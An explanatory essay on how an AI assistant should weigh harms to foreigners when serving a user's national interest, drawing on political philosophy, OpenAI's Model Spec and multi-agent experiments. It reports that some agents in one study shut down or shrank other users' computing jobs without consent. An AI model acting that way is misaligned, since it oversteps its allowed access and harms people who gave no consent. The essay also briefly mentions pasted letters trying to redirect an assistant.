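# Whose interests an AI assistant should weigh when a nation's advantage conflicts with the interests of humanity

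## When does helping one country mean harming others?

An AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model and answers questions, drafts documents and carries out tasks for its users. Some users work for governments, and many others want something for their own country, such as a factory, a better trade deal or an advantage in talks with a neighbour. Helping them can harm people abroad, who usually have no part in the conversation and never learn that it took place. The question is how much weight the assistant should give those people's losses when it decides what to help with and how.

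"The interests of humanity" means the interests of everyone the work affects, including the user's compatriots. A national advantage doesn't conflict with those interests just because someone abroad would have preferred a different outcome. The hard cases are those where outsiders lose a great deal, or lose through means they could fairly object to.

### Instructions and interests

A developer is a company that trains a model, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. An operator is a business or agency that builds a product on the model and instructs it. (OpenAI's documents call operators "developers".) A user is the person who converses with the product or sets it a task. All three are principals, meaning the assistant acts on their instructions. A non-user gives the assistant no instructions but is affected by its work. If a trade ministry builds a drafting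 tool on a commercial model, the ministry is the operator and the desk officer is the user. The cocoa growers whose exports the officer's draft will tax are non-users.

Little in the design of assistants accounts for the growers. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that affect people other than the user, and describes systems still organised around one person. The standard chat format has a single slot for human input. Training on human preferences commonly reduces feedback to one score, with no separate record of people who want different things. The paper's examples of non-users are mostly people nearby, such as a bystander whose speech a device picks up, but its definition includes anyone exposed to an assistant's outputs or actions, which covers the growers.

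People who have no authority to instruct an assistant can still have interests it should weigh. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from OpenAI's fixed rules down through messages from OpenAI, the operator and the user. Quoted text, web pages and the output of software tools come last and have no authority by default. If the desk officer pastes in a letter from the growers' association demanding that nobody recommend the new duty, the assistant should not obey it. Otherwise, anybody who could plant a sentence on a web page could take control of the assistant. But the letter is still evidence that the duty would hurt people, and the growers' lack of authority does not make their loss any smaller. OpenAI lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its aims, and recognises that an assistant can do harm simply by following instructions.

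OpenAI replaced that text on 29 October 2026 with a version organised around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

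### What controls the assistant's behaviour

A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, is a developer's published target for how its models should act. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it usually writes the Spec for a point between the present and three months ahead, that its released models do not yet fully match the text, and that it writes mainly for human readers. A usage policy, by contrast, sets out what customers may do with the model. The company enforces this policy, partly by monitoring accounts, and can act even when the model detected no problem.

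The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator usually writes it, and users often can't see it. (OpenAI splits this layer in two and uses the name "system message" only for its own instructions.) A ministry could use a system prompt to limit its tool to trade law or to tell the model whom it is working for, but not to remove the developer's fixed rules.

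A single request can involve all of these. Suppose a firm wants a few hundred social media posts in the voices of voters in another country. The behaviour document is relevant to whether the model should write them. If the system prompt describes the firm as an advertising agency testing slogans, the model may have no sign of what the posts are for, and each may look harmless on its own. The usage policy still lets the AI company close the account once it finds out their purpose. OpenAI concedes that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely has full information about the user's situation, intent or later use of the work.

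### Three kinds of national request

Some requests that help one country also help others. A health ministry's better plan for containing an outbreak also protects neighbouring countries, and a good flood forecast helps both states that share a river. It is clear without any theory of impartiality that an assistant should help with such requests.

Other requests involve open competition, where somebody has to lose. For example, an assistant might help one of two countries improve its bid to host a battery plant. If that bid wins, the other country loses jobs it had reason to hope for. But both countries knew the rules, the company could compare their offers, and neither side lied or threatened anyone.

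A country can also gain by force, deception or secret intrusion. It might break into the rival bidder's files, for example, or forge a safety report about the rival's factory. These gains differ in how the country wins them, even though the prize may be the same battery plant and the other country may lose the same number of jobs.

An honest bid can cause others to lose out just as a theft can, so "at others' expense" cannot by itself mark a request as wrong. The classic statement of this point is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859): a person pursuing a legitimate object often "necessarily and therefore legitimately causes pain or loss to others". Mill's examples are crowded professions and competitive examinations, where one person's success means another's disappointment. He says society gives the losers no right to be spared this suffering, and intervenes only when the winner used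 "fraud or treachery, and force". He reasons that mankind is better off overall when such losses don't deter people from pursuing their aims. *Principle, Pragmatism and Piecework in On Liberty*, a scholarly reading of the book, explains that for Mill, harm to others is necessary but not sufficient to justify interference, which must also do more good than harm.

*Social Priors* (2026), an experiment on language models, sorts conduct in much the same way. It asked models to divide 100 points of probability among possible purposes of everyday AI use. One option was advancing the requester's own legitimate goals through authorised means that respect other people's rights. Another was gaining advantage over people, or imposing costs on them, through deception, coercion, manipulation, rule evasion or unauthorised action. A requester who wins fairly and leaves a rival poorer still falls under the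 legitimate option, because the other option covers costs only when they are imposed by those means.

Sorting requests by the means they involve has weaknesses, however, and these matter more between countries than within one. Mill was asking when society may stop a person from acting. An assistant that declines to help has not stopped anyone, and people often turn down lawful but mean-spirited work without having to give much justification. But one model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and a refusal repeated across all of them starts to look like a rule. Mill also granted that many of these conflicts come from bad institutions. Within a country, a losing bidder still has courts, welfare payments and a vote. A poor country that loses to a rich one has far less protection, so "the general interest of mankind" is a shakier defence of its loss. Force is not always wrong either, since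 a state under invasion uses it too. Considering the means helps identify which questions to ask about a request, but the answer still depends on the size of the loss and who bears it.

### Three cases

The following cases are invented, and later sections return to them.

An official in a large, rich country asks an assistant to design import duties on cocoa products. The duties will exempt raw beans and tax processed cocoa heavily, so that the profitable processing stays at home. The official wants foreign suppliers to absorb as much of the cost as possible. Most of those suppliers are in one poor country that exports little else.

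Before talks on fishing rights, a foreign ministry employee asks an AI assistant for a profile of the five people who will lead the other delegation. The employee asks first about their speeches and the concessions they made in earlier talks, then about their tempers, debts and marriages.

A contractor asks an AI assistant for several hundred short posts, written as if by ordinary voters in another country, that favour the candidate friendlier to the contractor's own government. The posts would be part of a covert influence operation, an organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it.

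The posts are the easiest to classify, because the plan depends on deceiving their readers. It would depend on deception even if the favoured candidate were the better one.

The profile could fall under any of the three headings. A delegation that understands its counterparts may reach a deal that suits both sides sooner, or it may just bargain harder. Information about their debts and marriages is useful mainly as leverage, and the employee could go from asking about speeches to asking about debts in one follow-up message.

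The tariff is the most awkward case. It resembles open competition in that the official publishes the schedule and lies to nobody, but the state compels people to pay the duty. The domestic processors who benefit are also asking for the immunity from competition that Mill said losing competitors had no right to. The tariff's harm could be the most serious of the three, since it falls on people with very little, and no rule against deception or intrusion would cover it.

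### Equal service and impartiality

The assistant could offer equal service, giving the same help with the same request whatever the user's country. It would then design tariffs for the cocoa exporter as readily as for the importer, and profile either delegation with the same skill. This would rule out one kind of national partiality, in which a model works harder for its home government than for a foreign one.

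Impartiality toward non-users means giving equal weight to the equal interests of people outside the conversation, whatever their nationality. This differs from serving all users equally. Suppose a certain kind of request benefits the asking country by 3 units and harms another country by 5. If two countries each make the request against the other and the assistant serves both, each ends up at 3 − 5 = −2, which is worse than if the assistant had refused both. If the benefit is 5 and the harm is 3, serving both leaves each country 2 units better off. Both cases meet the standard of equal service, because that standard covers only how the assistant treats its users relative to one another and leaves out the harm their requests do to others.

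Offering countries the same help does not give them the same power. When a large importer taxes a good, it buys less of it, which can push down the world price, so foreign sellers bear part of the tax. A small country buys too little to have that effect. The cocoa exporter could receive an equally good tariff schedule and find it useless for responding to a larger country's tariffs.

An assistant can also weigh people's interests equally when service is unequal. A company might not offer its assistant in the exporter's country at all, but the assistant can still give the growers' losses full weight when an official elsewhere asks about cocoa. This kind of impartiality also allows an assistant to work for one side. It can write one country's bid for the battery plant and still count the other country's loss in full, on the grounds that fair tenders leave both better off over time.

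### The four-party account

The best-known attempt to put non-users into a definition of a well-behaved assistant comes from Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long report from a group led by researchers at Google DeepMind. "Alignment" is the field's word for making an AI system pursue the right goals, and people often picture it as a match between one system and one person. Gabriel and colleagues argue for four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes users and non-users alike. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours

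- itself, at the expense of the user or of society;
- the user, at the expense of society;
- the developer, at the expense of the user or of society;
- society, at the expense of the user.

An assistant can also fail by harming the user or society without benefiting anyone. One example of society gaining at the user's expense is a technology that unduly limits users' freedom for the sake of national security.

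The most important word here is "disproportionately", because Gabriel and colleagues accept that an assistant may lean toward its user. Personal help is the point of having an assistant, and they say strict impartiality may not be required. They also doubt that weighing benefits against harms is always the right method, and would settle some conflicts by rights, which hold regardless of the total benefits and harms. An appeal to rights helps in the case of the negotiators, who have a claim to privacy, but less in the case of the cocoa growers, who have no obvious right to sell processed cocoa to anyone unless a treaty grants it.

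The covert posts fit the account neatly because the user gains at society's expense. Whether the tariff fits depends on which society is meant. If it is the importing country, the official and the home processors gain and the assistant looks well aligned, though shoppers who pay more for chocolate might disagree. If it is everyone, the same tariff schedule may be a clear failure of alignment. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there are really many societies, allow that the term may cover the claims of all of them, and leave the systematic treatment to future work.

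Later work has kept the four parties without filling that gap. Gabriel and Keeling returned to the normative side of alignment in *A matter of principle?* (2025), which presents alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) starts from their model and concentrates on the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that developers owe to users, as trustees do to beneficiaries. It takes no position on whether such duties apply to the other pairings. As the account stands, developers owe these duties to particular people who have come to rely on the system, and a grower who has never signed up is not one of them. A developer could fulfil them for every user in every country and still owe the growers nothing on this basis.

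Gabriel and colleagues want the proportions to be set by principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation and actively endorses. They worry that when a model is used around the world, the people who rated its answers during training end up shaping how it treats people quite unlike themselves. Deliberation can also leave out people affected by the outcome. If the importing country holds an open debate, fair to every citizen, about how its assistants should handle trade policy, the cocoa growers still have no say in it.

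## Should an assistant favour its user's country?

Most people would find it normal for the importing country to debate its cocoa tariff without consulting the growers. Governments put their own citizens first, and citizens expect them to. Philosophers disagree about what could justify this. Their answers matter here because perhaps only some of a citizen's reasons for favouring compatriots carry over to an assistant working for that citizen.

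### Why compatriots might come first

The modern debate starts with Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer argues that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. He draws from this the principle that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do so. It makes no moral difference, he adds, whether the person in danger is a neighbour's child or a stranger in Bengal. Since a modest donation can prevent a death from famine, he concludes that well-off people have a duty to donate, just as they have a duty to rescue the child.

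Singer (2004) says in *Outsiders* that, as far as he knows, nobody has disputed the point about distance as such. His critics dispute the further claim that people owe a stranger as much help as a neighbour's child. The political theorist David Miller replies in *And Who is My Neighbour?* that in the pond case the duty falls on one person, because the child is right there and nobody else can help. A famine victim, he argues, is one among millions, as is each possible donor, so nobody in particular has the duty. This may explain why a given donor owes nothing to a given victim, but it is much weaker support for the claim that all the donors together owe nothing.

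Miller bases his own case for partiality on relationships. Friends and relatives owe one another things they don't owe strangers, and these duties are part of what friendship and family are. He argues that a nation is also a community, although most of its members never meet, because they share memories and want to go on living together. So compatriots, in his view, also owe one another more than they owe foreigners.

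It is doubtful that the case for favouring friends extends to nations. Singer points out that people once found duties to their own race just as obvious, so a strong feeling of obligation proves little. Miller's partial answer, in *Reasonable Partiality Towards Compatriots*, is that a group creates special duties only if it is valuable in itself and not inherently unjust, and the duties are integral to its members' relationships. That gives him grounds to reject racial favouritism, but he still has to show that nations meet all three conditions. Even if they do, he says, governments must balance duties to compatriots against human rights and fairness to outsiders.

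Singer instead asks whether favouritism makes sense from an impartial point of view. Parents' favouritism towards their children passes this test. Some early Israeli kibbutzim raised all their children together and discouraged special affection, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to hold their own. Suppressing that attachment would take a great deal of effort and probably leave the children worse off. Singer doubts that the same is true of favouring compatriots, because most people feel little urge to help someone just for being a fellow citizen, except during wars and other crises.

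Nussbaum (1994), in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, defends the cosmopolitan view that a person's first allegiance is to humanity as a whole. She calls a person's place of birth an accident and argues that it should not become a barrier between people. This argument is insufficient alone, because nobody chooses their parents either, and Nussbaum accepts that parents may give their own children more love and care. Her better argument is that special care for one's own sphere is acceptable because it works out well for people in general, since politics, like childcare, goes badly if everyone feels equally responsible for everybody. *Our Country Right or Wrong*, a reply in the Boston Review, objects that people give their loyalty to familiar communities rather than to abstractions.

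*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) gives the most precise version of the idea about results. If hundreds of people on a beach all dive in to save a struggling swimmer, several may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Her special duty to the swimmer is just everyone's general duty assigned to one person. A hospital likewise assigns each patient a particular doctor. Goodin thinks borders work the same way, by matching each person with a state responsible for protecting them.

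Under this justification, a state may press its own citizens' claims only on the presumption that everyone has a protector. When someone's protector is missing, unwilling or too weak, responsibility for that person returns to everybody else, and it becomes wrong for a state to push its citizens' claims hard against theirs. States also need enough resources to look after the people in their charge. Goodin concludes that in the present world giving priority to compatriots is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong. Singer adds that efficiency favours sending money abroad, because $1,000 is three times the average annual income in some countries but would barely keep a family for a month in a rich one.

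### Withholding help and doing harm

Singer and Miller argue mainly about aid, or what people owe to outsiders they have done nothing to. The covert posts and the tariff would both do something to outsiders. Miller defends partiality, but he says that the duties people owe to everyone are mostly duties not to cause harm, and he reads these broadly. They rule out killing and injuring, but also taking other people's resources, imposing political authority on them without consent, and forcing them into one-sided trading relationships. On Miller's view, a government can spend its health budget at home, but it can't exploit foreigners to fund it.

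Goodin goes further, finding that states must treat foreigners better than citizens in some ways. He uses long-standing legal principles as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. A British government that needs ships may requisition a British ship in Dutch waters, but it may not requisition a Dutch ship in British waters except in an extreme emergency. It may dam a river even if this harms citizens downstream, but not if it harms people across a border. When Goodin wrote, American law capped a nuclear plant operator's liability at $560 million, but the cap would not have limited what Canadians could claim if a reactor in Detroit had melted down.

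One explanation is that a country is a club whose members accept extra burdens in return for extra benefits, while outsiders have neither. Goodin rejects it because it would count the wrong people as members. Guest workers contribute for years but miss out on many benefits, while some people with severe disabilities will always receive more than they contribute, and hardly anyone thinks a country should expel them. Goodin instead explains the difference between members and outsiders by which state is responsible for them. Each state may ask the people in its charge to make sacrifices for their common good, but it has no such claim on people in another state's charge.

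None of this settles the cocoa tariff. States tax imports all the time, and none of Goodin's examples is a tariff. The official could say that the importing country is only setting terms for entry to its own market and the growers are free to sell elsewhere. But if they have nowhere else to sell, that freedom means little, and the tariff starts to look like the one-sided trade on Miller's list. The tariff illustrates a problem Brock raises in *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice*, which is that Miller leaves it unclear how strong the duties to outsiders are and who has to meet them.

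### Do a citizen's reasons pass to an assistant?

An assistant has no nationality. It pays no taxes, can't be conscripted, and may work for officials in both the importing and the exporting country on the same day. If special duties come from belonging to a nation, as Miller thinks, the assistant has none of its own toward the official's compatriots. Nor does it need the allowance that Singer and Nussbaum make for human attachments. Parents would be miserable if they were forbidden to favour their own children, but nobody has shown that a language model would suffer from having to treat countries impartially. A model may well pick up a preference for some countries in training, but that would be a bias to correct and shouldn't be respected as loyalty.

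Goodin's account looks more promising, because a community could in principle assign a responsibility to a machine. But a desk officer who gives the assistant a task has not appointed it protector of the nation, and someone in the growers' trade ministry may be using the same model.

A citizen's reasons for favouring their country can still give an assistant indirect reasons to do so. A Chilean accountant can keep the books of a Danish charity without feeling anything for Denmark, because she has taken the job and works towards the charity's aims. An assistant could serve the official's aims in the same way. It would be acting out of loyalty to a client, and the user's country would matter only because the user cares about it. A user who asks for a neutral comparison of two countries' trade policies has given the assistant no reason to favour either one.

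The reasons an assistant takes on from its client can't be better than the client's own. If the official has no right to exploit the growers, the assistant doesn't gain one by working for the official. It would need a separate justification based on its role, of the kind lawyers often claim.

### What a role can permit

Role morality is the idea that a job can change what its holder may or must do. Pogge (2006) writes that some roles make it appropriate "to disregard certain otherwise weighty considerations". A defence lawyer may seek the acquittal of a client she believes guilty, and a negotiator may try to get the best terms for her side without asking who needs them more.

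Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, thinks professionals claim far more of this freedom than they can justify. He imagines a country called Badland, where everyone lies and cheats for personal gain. In neighbouring Roland, people hire trustees to lie and cheat for them, and everyone is also someone else's trustee. The same people suffer the same harms, yet the citizens of Roland are proud of how faithfully they serve their clients. Applbaum doesn't think hiring trustees improves anything, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force. Giving the act a professional name doesn't help either, since a lawyer who deliberately causes a false belief has still deceived someone, even if she calls it zealous advocacy.

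The usual defence of such roles is that moral work, like other work, goes better when people divide it up. Each side has an advocate, and the contest between them brings out everything that matters. Applbaum argues that anyone who makes this defence has to show how the mechanism works, for instance how misleading political advertising leads to legitimate government. They also have to show that each act within a good system is acceptable, which doesn't follow from the system being good. It may be good for a society to contain many conflicting beliefs, but that doesn't make it acceptable for people to spread claims they think are false.

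Applbaum does allow an exception based on fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should carry their share of its burdens. He argues that this principle can sometimes permit actions as well as require them, so deceiving or pressuring another player may be acceptable in a game from which both willingly benefit. A diplomat who conceals the lowest fishing quota her government would accept seems to qualify, because the other delegation is doing the same and each side would rather have talks on those terms than no talks. Fair play does not permit her to use a counterpart's debts to frighten him, since he could reasonably reject a practice that allowed blackmail.

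The covert posts are even harder to justify. Applbaum notes that voters may expect deception from politicians, but expecting it is different from consenting to it. Foreign voters who think they are reading their neighbours' opinions may not even expect to be deceived.

Goodin draws a parallel with attorneys, who may press a case as hard as they can only if everyone has representation. The cocoa growers' government is a weak advocate, even if it employs trade lawyers, because it depends on one export and is dealing with its largest customer. Nobody represents the growers in the official's conversation with the assistant.

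### When both countries can act

Applbaum's list of poor excuses includes "somebody else will do it anyway" and "if I hold back, somebody worse will do it". These excuses are harder to dismiss when the actors are states. The table applies the earlier figures, a gain of 3 units for the country that acts and a loss of 5 for the other, to a covert campaign of fake posts. Each cell gives country A's result first and country B's second.

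| | B holds back | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **A acts** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B abstains, A gets 3 by acting and 0 by abstaining. If B acts, A gets −2 by acting and −5 by abstaining. Acting is better for A by 3 units either way, and the same is true for B. But if both act, each gets −2, whereas each would get 0 if both abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises here whenever acting benefits the side that acts but harms the other side by more.

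If an assistant refuses both countries, and neither has another way to act, they both stay at 0. Even a purely self-interested government could welcome the refusal, as long as it applied to both sides. John Rawls, as Singer recounts, thought that no people would accept a principle that counted another people's benefits as outweighing its own hardships, but neither country has to accept such a principle to support the refusal.

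However, countries usually have other ways to act. Suppose that after the refusal A manages the act by other means with probability *p*, and B with probability *q*. A's expected result is then 3*p* − 5*q*, compared with −2 if the assistant had served both. If A has no other means (*p* = 0), it is still better off with the refusal as long as *q* is below 0.4. If *q* is higher, A would prefer an assistant that helped both countries. The two countries' combined result is −2(*p* + *q*), which can't be worse than the −4 they get when both act, so someone who gives them equal weight has no reason to object to the refusal. Someone who cares only about A would first need to know what B can do without the assistant.

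The example's case for restraint also doesn't extend to weak countries, because A has a selfish reason to hold back only if B can retaliate. If A imports most of the world's cocoa and B can do nothing in return, A gets 3 by acting against B and 0 by holding back. An argument for sparing B then has to appeal directly to B's interests, as Singer and Goodin do.

### What happens when everyone has their own agent

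*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether a group is worse off when each user has a separate AI agent working for them than when one agent serves everyone. The experiments used five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing an overnight budget for AI computing, programmers competing to get their changes into a software release, urgent patients needing slots at a fully booked clinic, and groups arranging meals or trips together.

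These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with team members able to message one another.

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

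In the group bookings, one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Many of these failures came from agents doing nothing or acting without the information they needed, rather than from pushing too hard for their users, so they don't prove that loyal agents make everyone worse off. When the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered.

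Some of the behaviour looks like conflict. In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. The total value of completed work was usually higher in runs with this interference than in runs of the same scenario without it. But an act can raise the total and still wrong the person whose job is shut down, so the group's total can't be the only test of how an agent should behave.

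The study did not involve states, and there are good reasons not to apply its findings to them. Its single agent saw every request and could act on all of them, but no institution can do the same for governments. The users' requests also allowed useful compromises, whereas a state may want its rival to lose.

Two findings seem more likely to apply to countries. Copies of the same model still failed to coordinate when each had its own user, so two trade ministries won't get a cooperative result just because they both use Claude. Shared instructions also helped a lot. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents, among other things, to book urgent patients that day rather than offer them an alternative, and to finish the booking before ending the call. With the best set of instructions, the Opus 5 teams' success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Agents can evidently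 serve separate people and still get good results for the group if they all follow good rules. But the researchers knew what a good outcome was when they wrote those rules, and countries often disagree about that.

### Three positions

An assistant could do anything lawful that its user asked, as a devoted lawyer might, and leave outsiders to their own governments, courts and treaties. Users would know what to expect. The limits would come from institutions that people can vote out, rather than from a model's opinions, and OpenAI gives a related argument against letting models judge the social good. But the law tends to protect outsiders least where they are most vulnerable. The importing country's parliament can make almost any cocoa tariff lawful at home, and the growers have no vote there. A defender of this approach can reply that an assistant that set itself above the law would be more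 dangerous than a harsh tariff. That is a good reason for the assistant not to sabotage lawful policies, but a weak reason for it to help with all of them, since declining a task breaks no law.

At the other extreme, the assistant could weigh everyone's interests impartially in each case and help only when the total gain exceeds the total loss. The growers would count as much as anyone. But the assistant would have to predict a tariff's effect on world prices and village incomes using only what one side had told it. It would also refuse to help with an honest bid for a factory whenever the rival town needed the jobs more, and users could never be sure of its help. The best reply comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Singer follows here. Hare thought that people should use impartial reasoning to choose good general rules in a calm moment, and then mostly follow them without recalculating.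 This answers the objection but gives up case-by-case weighing, and it leaves open which rules would be best for everybody.

One plausible policy is for the assistant to serve its user loyally but limit the means it uses. It would write the bid, make the best honest case for it and keep its user's confidences, but it would not deceive outsiders, threaten them or break into their files. This fits Miller's duties not to harm, and it still lets the assistant withhold what a negotiator may fairly withhold. It is also the policy that keeps both countries out of the −2 cell when they have no other way to act, but its limits do not help the cocoa growers.

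Someone who holds this position can answer by adopting Goodin's condition as a second limit. Full advocacy is acceptable while the other side has a capable advocate, and becomes less so as the losses grow and the people bearing them have nobody to protect them. In the tariff case, the assistant's response could range from telling the official what the schedule would do to the growers to refusing to shift the cost onto them. With this second limit, the position seems the best of the three, but the assistant must now estimate how badly outsiders would suffer. That brings back some of the guesswork of impartial weighing, though only where the losses look severe.

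## What do developers' published documents say?

OpenAI's published rules come closest to loyal service within limits. Its models are supposed to work for the people who instruct them, while a fairly short list of fixed prohibitions protects everyone else. Neither its ranking of instructions nor the prohibitions it calls red lines include anything like Goodin's condition about people who have nobody to protect them.

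### Whose goal is it to benefit humanity?

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. The October 2025 Model Spec repeats this mission at the start (OpenAI, 2025), but OpenAI doesn't want ChatGPT to weigh each request against the interests of the world. Its March 2026 essay on the Spec describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should instead follow the chain of command, which ranks instructions by source, even if some people dislike the result in a particular case.

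Humanity is supposed to benefit less directly. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI's role is to release such tools step by step, prevent serious harm, and protect its licence to operate by avoiding legal and reputational damage. OpenAI seems to think that people who get good help with their own projects will mostly leave the world better off, provided it blocks the worst projects. This is plausible for homework and software, but less so for a tariff meant to shift a cost from one country to another. The concern with legal damage could even favour powerful countries, because a government with a large market can hurt OpenAI far more than the cocoa growers' government can.

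The mission still has a small effect on the model's behaviour. According to the March essay, the opening of the Spec should help settle doubts about how to apply the rest, though it is not a direct instruction. If a rule against manipulation leaves it unclear whether an assistant may write a misleading briefing for foreign journalists, the aim of preventing serious harm to "users or others" favours the stricter reading. The aim helps less in the growers' case, because a general aim can clarify an existing rule but can't create one about tariffs.

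### Does OpenAI's reason hold up?

OpenAI's reason is that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding a very wide range of moral questions. It would rather respect people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. This preference predates the essay. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's February 2025 announcement of a revision, encouraged models to give thoughtful answers on politically and culturally sensitive subjects "without promoting any particular agenda".

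The essay adds that more intelligence won't remove the problem. A more capable model gets better at mathematics because mathematics has right answers, but intelligence alone can't determine which moral trade-offs to make. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would make all the decisions.

The argument is strong when applied to relations between countries. A model that pursued humanity's good as OpenAI understood it would bring one American company's judgment into the politics of every country where people use it. An official in the growers' own government might ask for help with an export subsidy and find that the model treated subsidies as bad for the world. If that judgment was wrong, the model would repeat the mistake in every conversation on the subject.

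But the argument is aimed at a model that sets out to improve the world. An assistant could give weight to the growers' losses without doing that. Even without a theory of what is best for humanity, it could tell the official how much the growers stand to lose, or decline only the part of the task meant to shift losses onto them.

OpenAI also cannot avoid moral questions. It has already decided that its models must not help anyone make a bomb. Deciding that they should help with any tariff that no rule forbids is a moral decision too, and it favours whoever gives the instructions.

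Respect for autonomy is a good reason to help a user who wants to leave a steady job and open a bakery, and to keep the warnings short. When a request affects other people, their autonomy matters too. The cocoa official's freedom to choose a policy competes with the growers' freedom to make a living from what they grow, so someone who values autonomy has to compare the two and can't just defer to the user.

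Intellectual freedom is a stronger reason to help with some of the official's requests than with others. If the official asks how a duty on processed cocoa would affect world prices, a refusal would keep the official ignorant without helping the growers. If the official asks for the schedule of duties that makes foreign suppliers pay the most, that is a request for work, which an economist could turn down without restricting anyone's freedom of thought.

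OpenAI is right that people disagree about what a country owes to foreigners, but even Miller, who defends putting compatriots first, thinks governments may not exploit outsiders. A rule that gave some weight to severe losses abroad would probably win wider agreement than one that gave them equal weight. OpenAI would still have to decide which losses are severe enough, but it could publish the threshold and let people argue about it, as its essay recommends for value judgments in general.

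Most of the people who decide what the Spec says currently work at OpenAI. Anyone at the company can comment on it or propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from various departments approve the final version. OpenAI also collects public feedback. The growers could send some, but they would first need to know that the Spec exists and is relevant to their tariff.

### How a ministry's request moves through the chain of command

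In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI gives each instruction one of five levels of authority.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can set them aside |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody in a conversation, and not even OpenAI through a system message |
| System | The Spec, OpenAI's detailed policies and its system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | The operator, plus some defaults in the Spec | The operator can explicitly replace the defaults |
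| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Spec | The user or operator can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | The Spec | The user or operator, explicitly or by implication |

A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing.

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like a mistake. It should follow the rest. If two root-level rules conflict, it should do nothing. Between countries, doing nothing isn't always neutral, since it preserves any advantage one side already has.

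Suppose the trade ministry's system prompt tells its drafting tool to help staff with trade law and tariff schedules, and the desk officer asks it to draft the cocoa duties. OpenAI describes root-level rules as mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, directly cause physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command. An ordinary tariff does none of these. The request fits the ministry's instructions and no later message withdraws it, so the model should draft the schedule. The procedure does not have the model consider what the growers would lose, so their interests affect the outcome only if someone with authority has already written an instruction that protects them.

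The importing country's trade ministry, as the operator, could tell its tool to include an estimate of foreign job losses in every tariff proposal. The desk officer couldn't switch this off, because the operator outranks the user. A development agency might want such a rule, but the trade ministry has little reason to.

OpenAI gives operators wide latitude and expects competition to penalize those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users. This protects people who can switch to another product. The growers aren't customers, and competition could even hurt them if ministries prefer a tool that never mentions foreign job losses.

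Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, so only an explicit instruction can change them. OpenAI says this keeps a change of stance visible. It also offers some protection against national partiality. If the desk officer asks for an overview of the cocoa trade, the model should give a balanced one rather than favor the importing country just because the officer works there. The officer can still openly ask for a one-sided brief. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. That would rule out a hidden instruction such as one to take the American side in trade disputes.

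The March essay includes an example of lawful work that harms others, in which a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves of an answer that helps with the plan and covers regulation, competition and the difficulties of the market. It considers it a violation to dwell on whether the user can justify starting the company.

By analogy, the model should draft the cocoa duties without asking the official to defend them. The analogy is imperfect because most smokers chose to start smoking and can vote for tighter controls, whereas the growers neither chose the duty nor have a vote in the country that sets it. The example still allows the model to mention the growers. In a competent memo, the model would tell the official that factories abroad may close and that the exporting country may look for other buyers, because the official needs to know both. The official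 would then decide how much the growers' losses matter.

### Whom do the red lines protect?

The red lines are commitments that OpenAI makes for every deployment of its models. It won't let anyone use them to facilitate grave harms, including

- acts of violence such as war crimes, genocide, torture and forced labour;
- the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons;
- terrorism and child abuse;
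- persecution and mass surveillance.

It also rules out using the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy, or for "eroding participation in civic processes". A separate commitment covers individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI.

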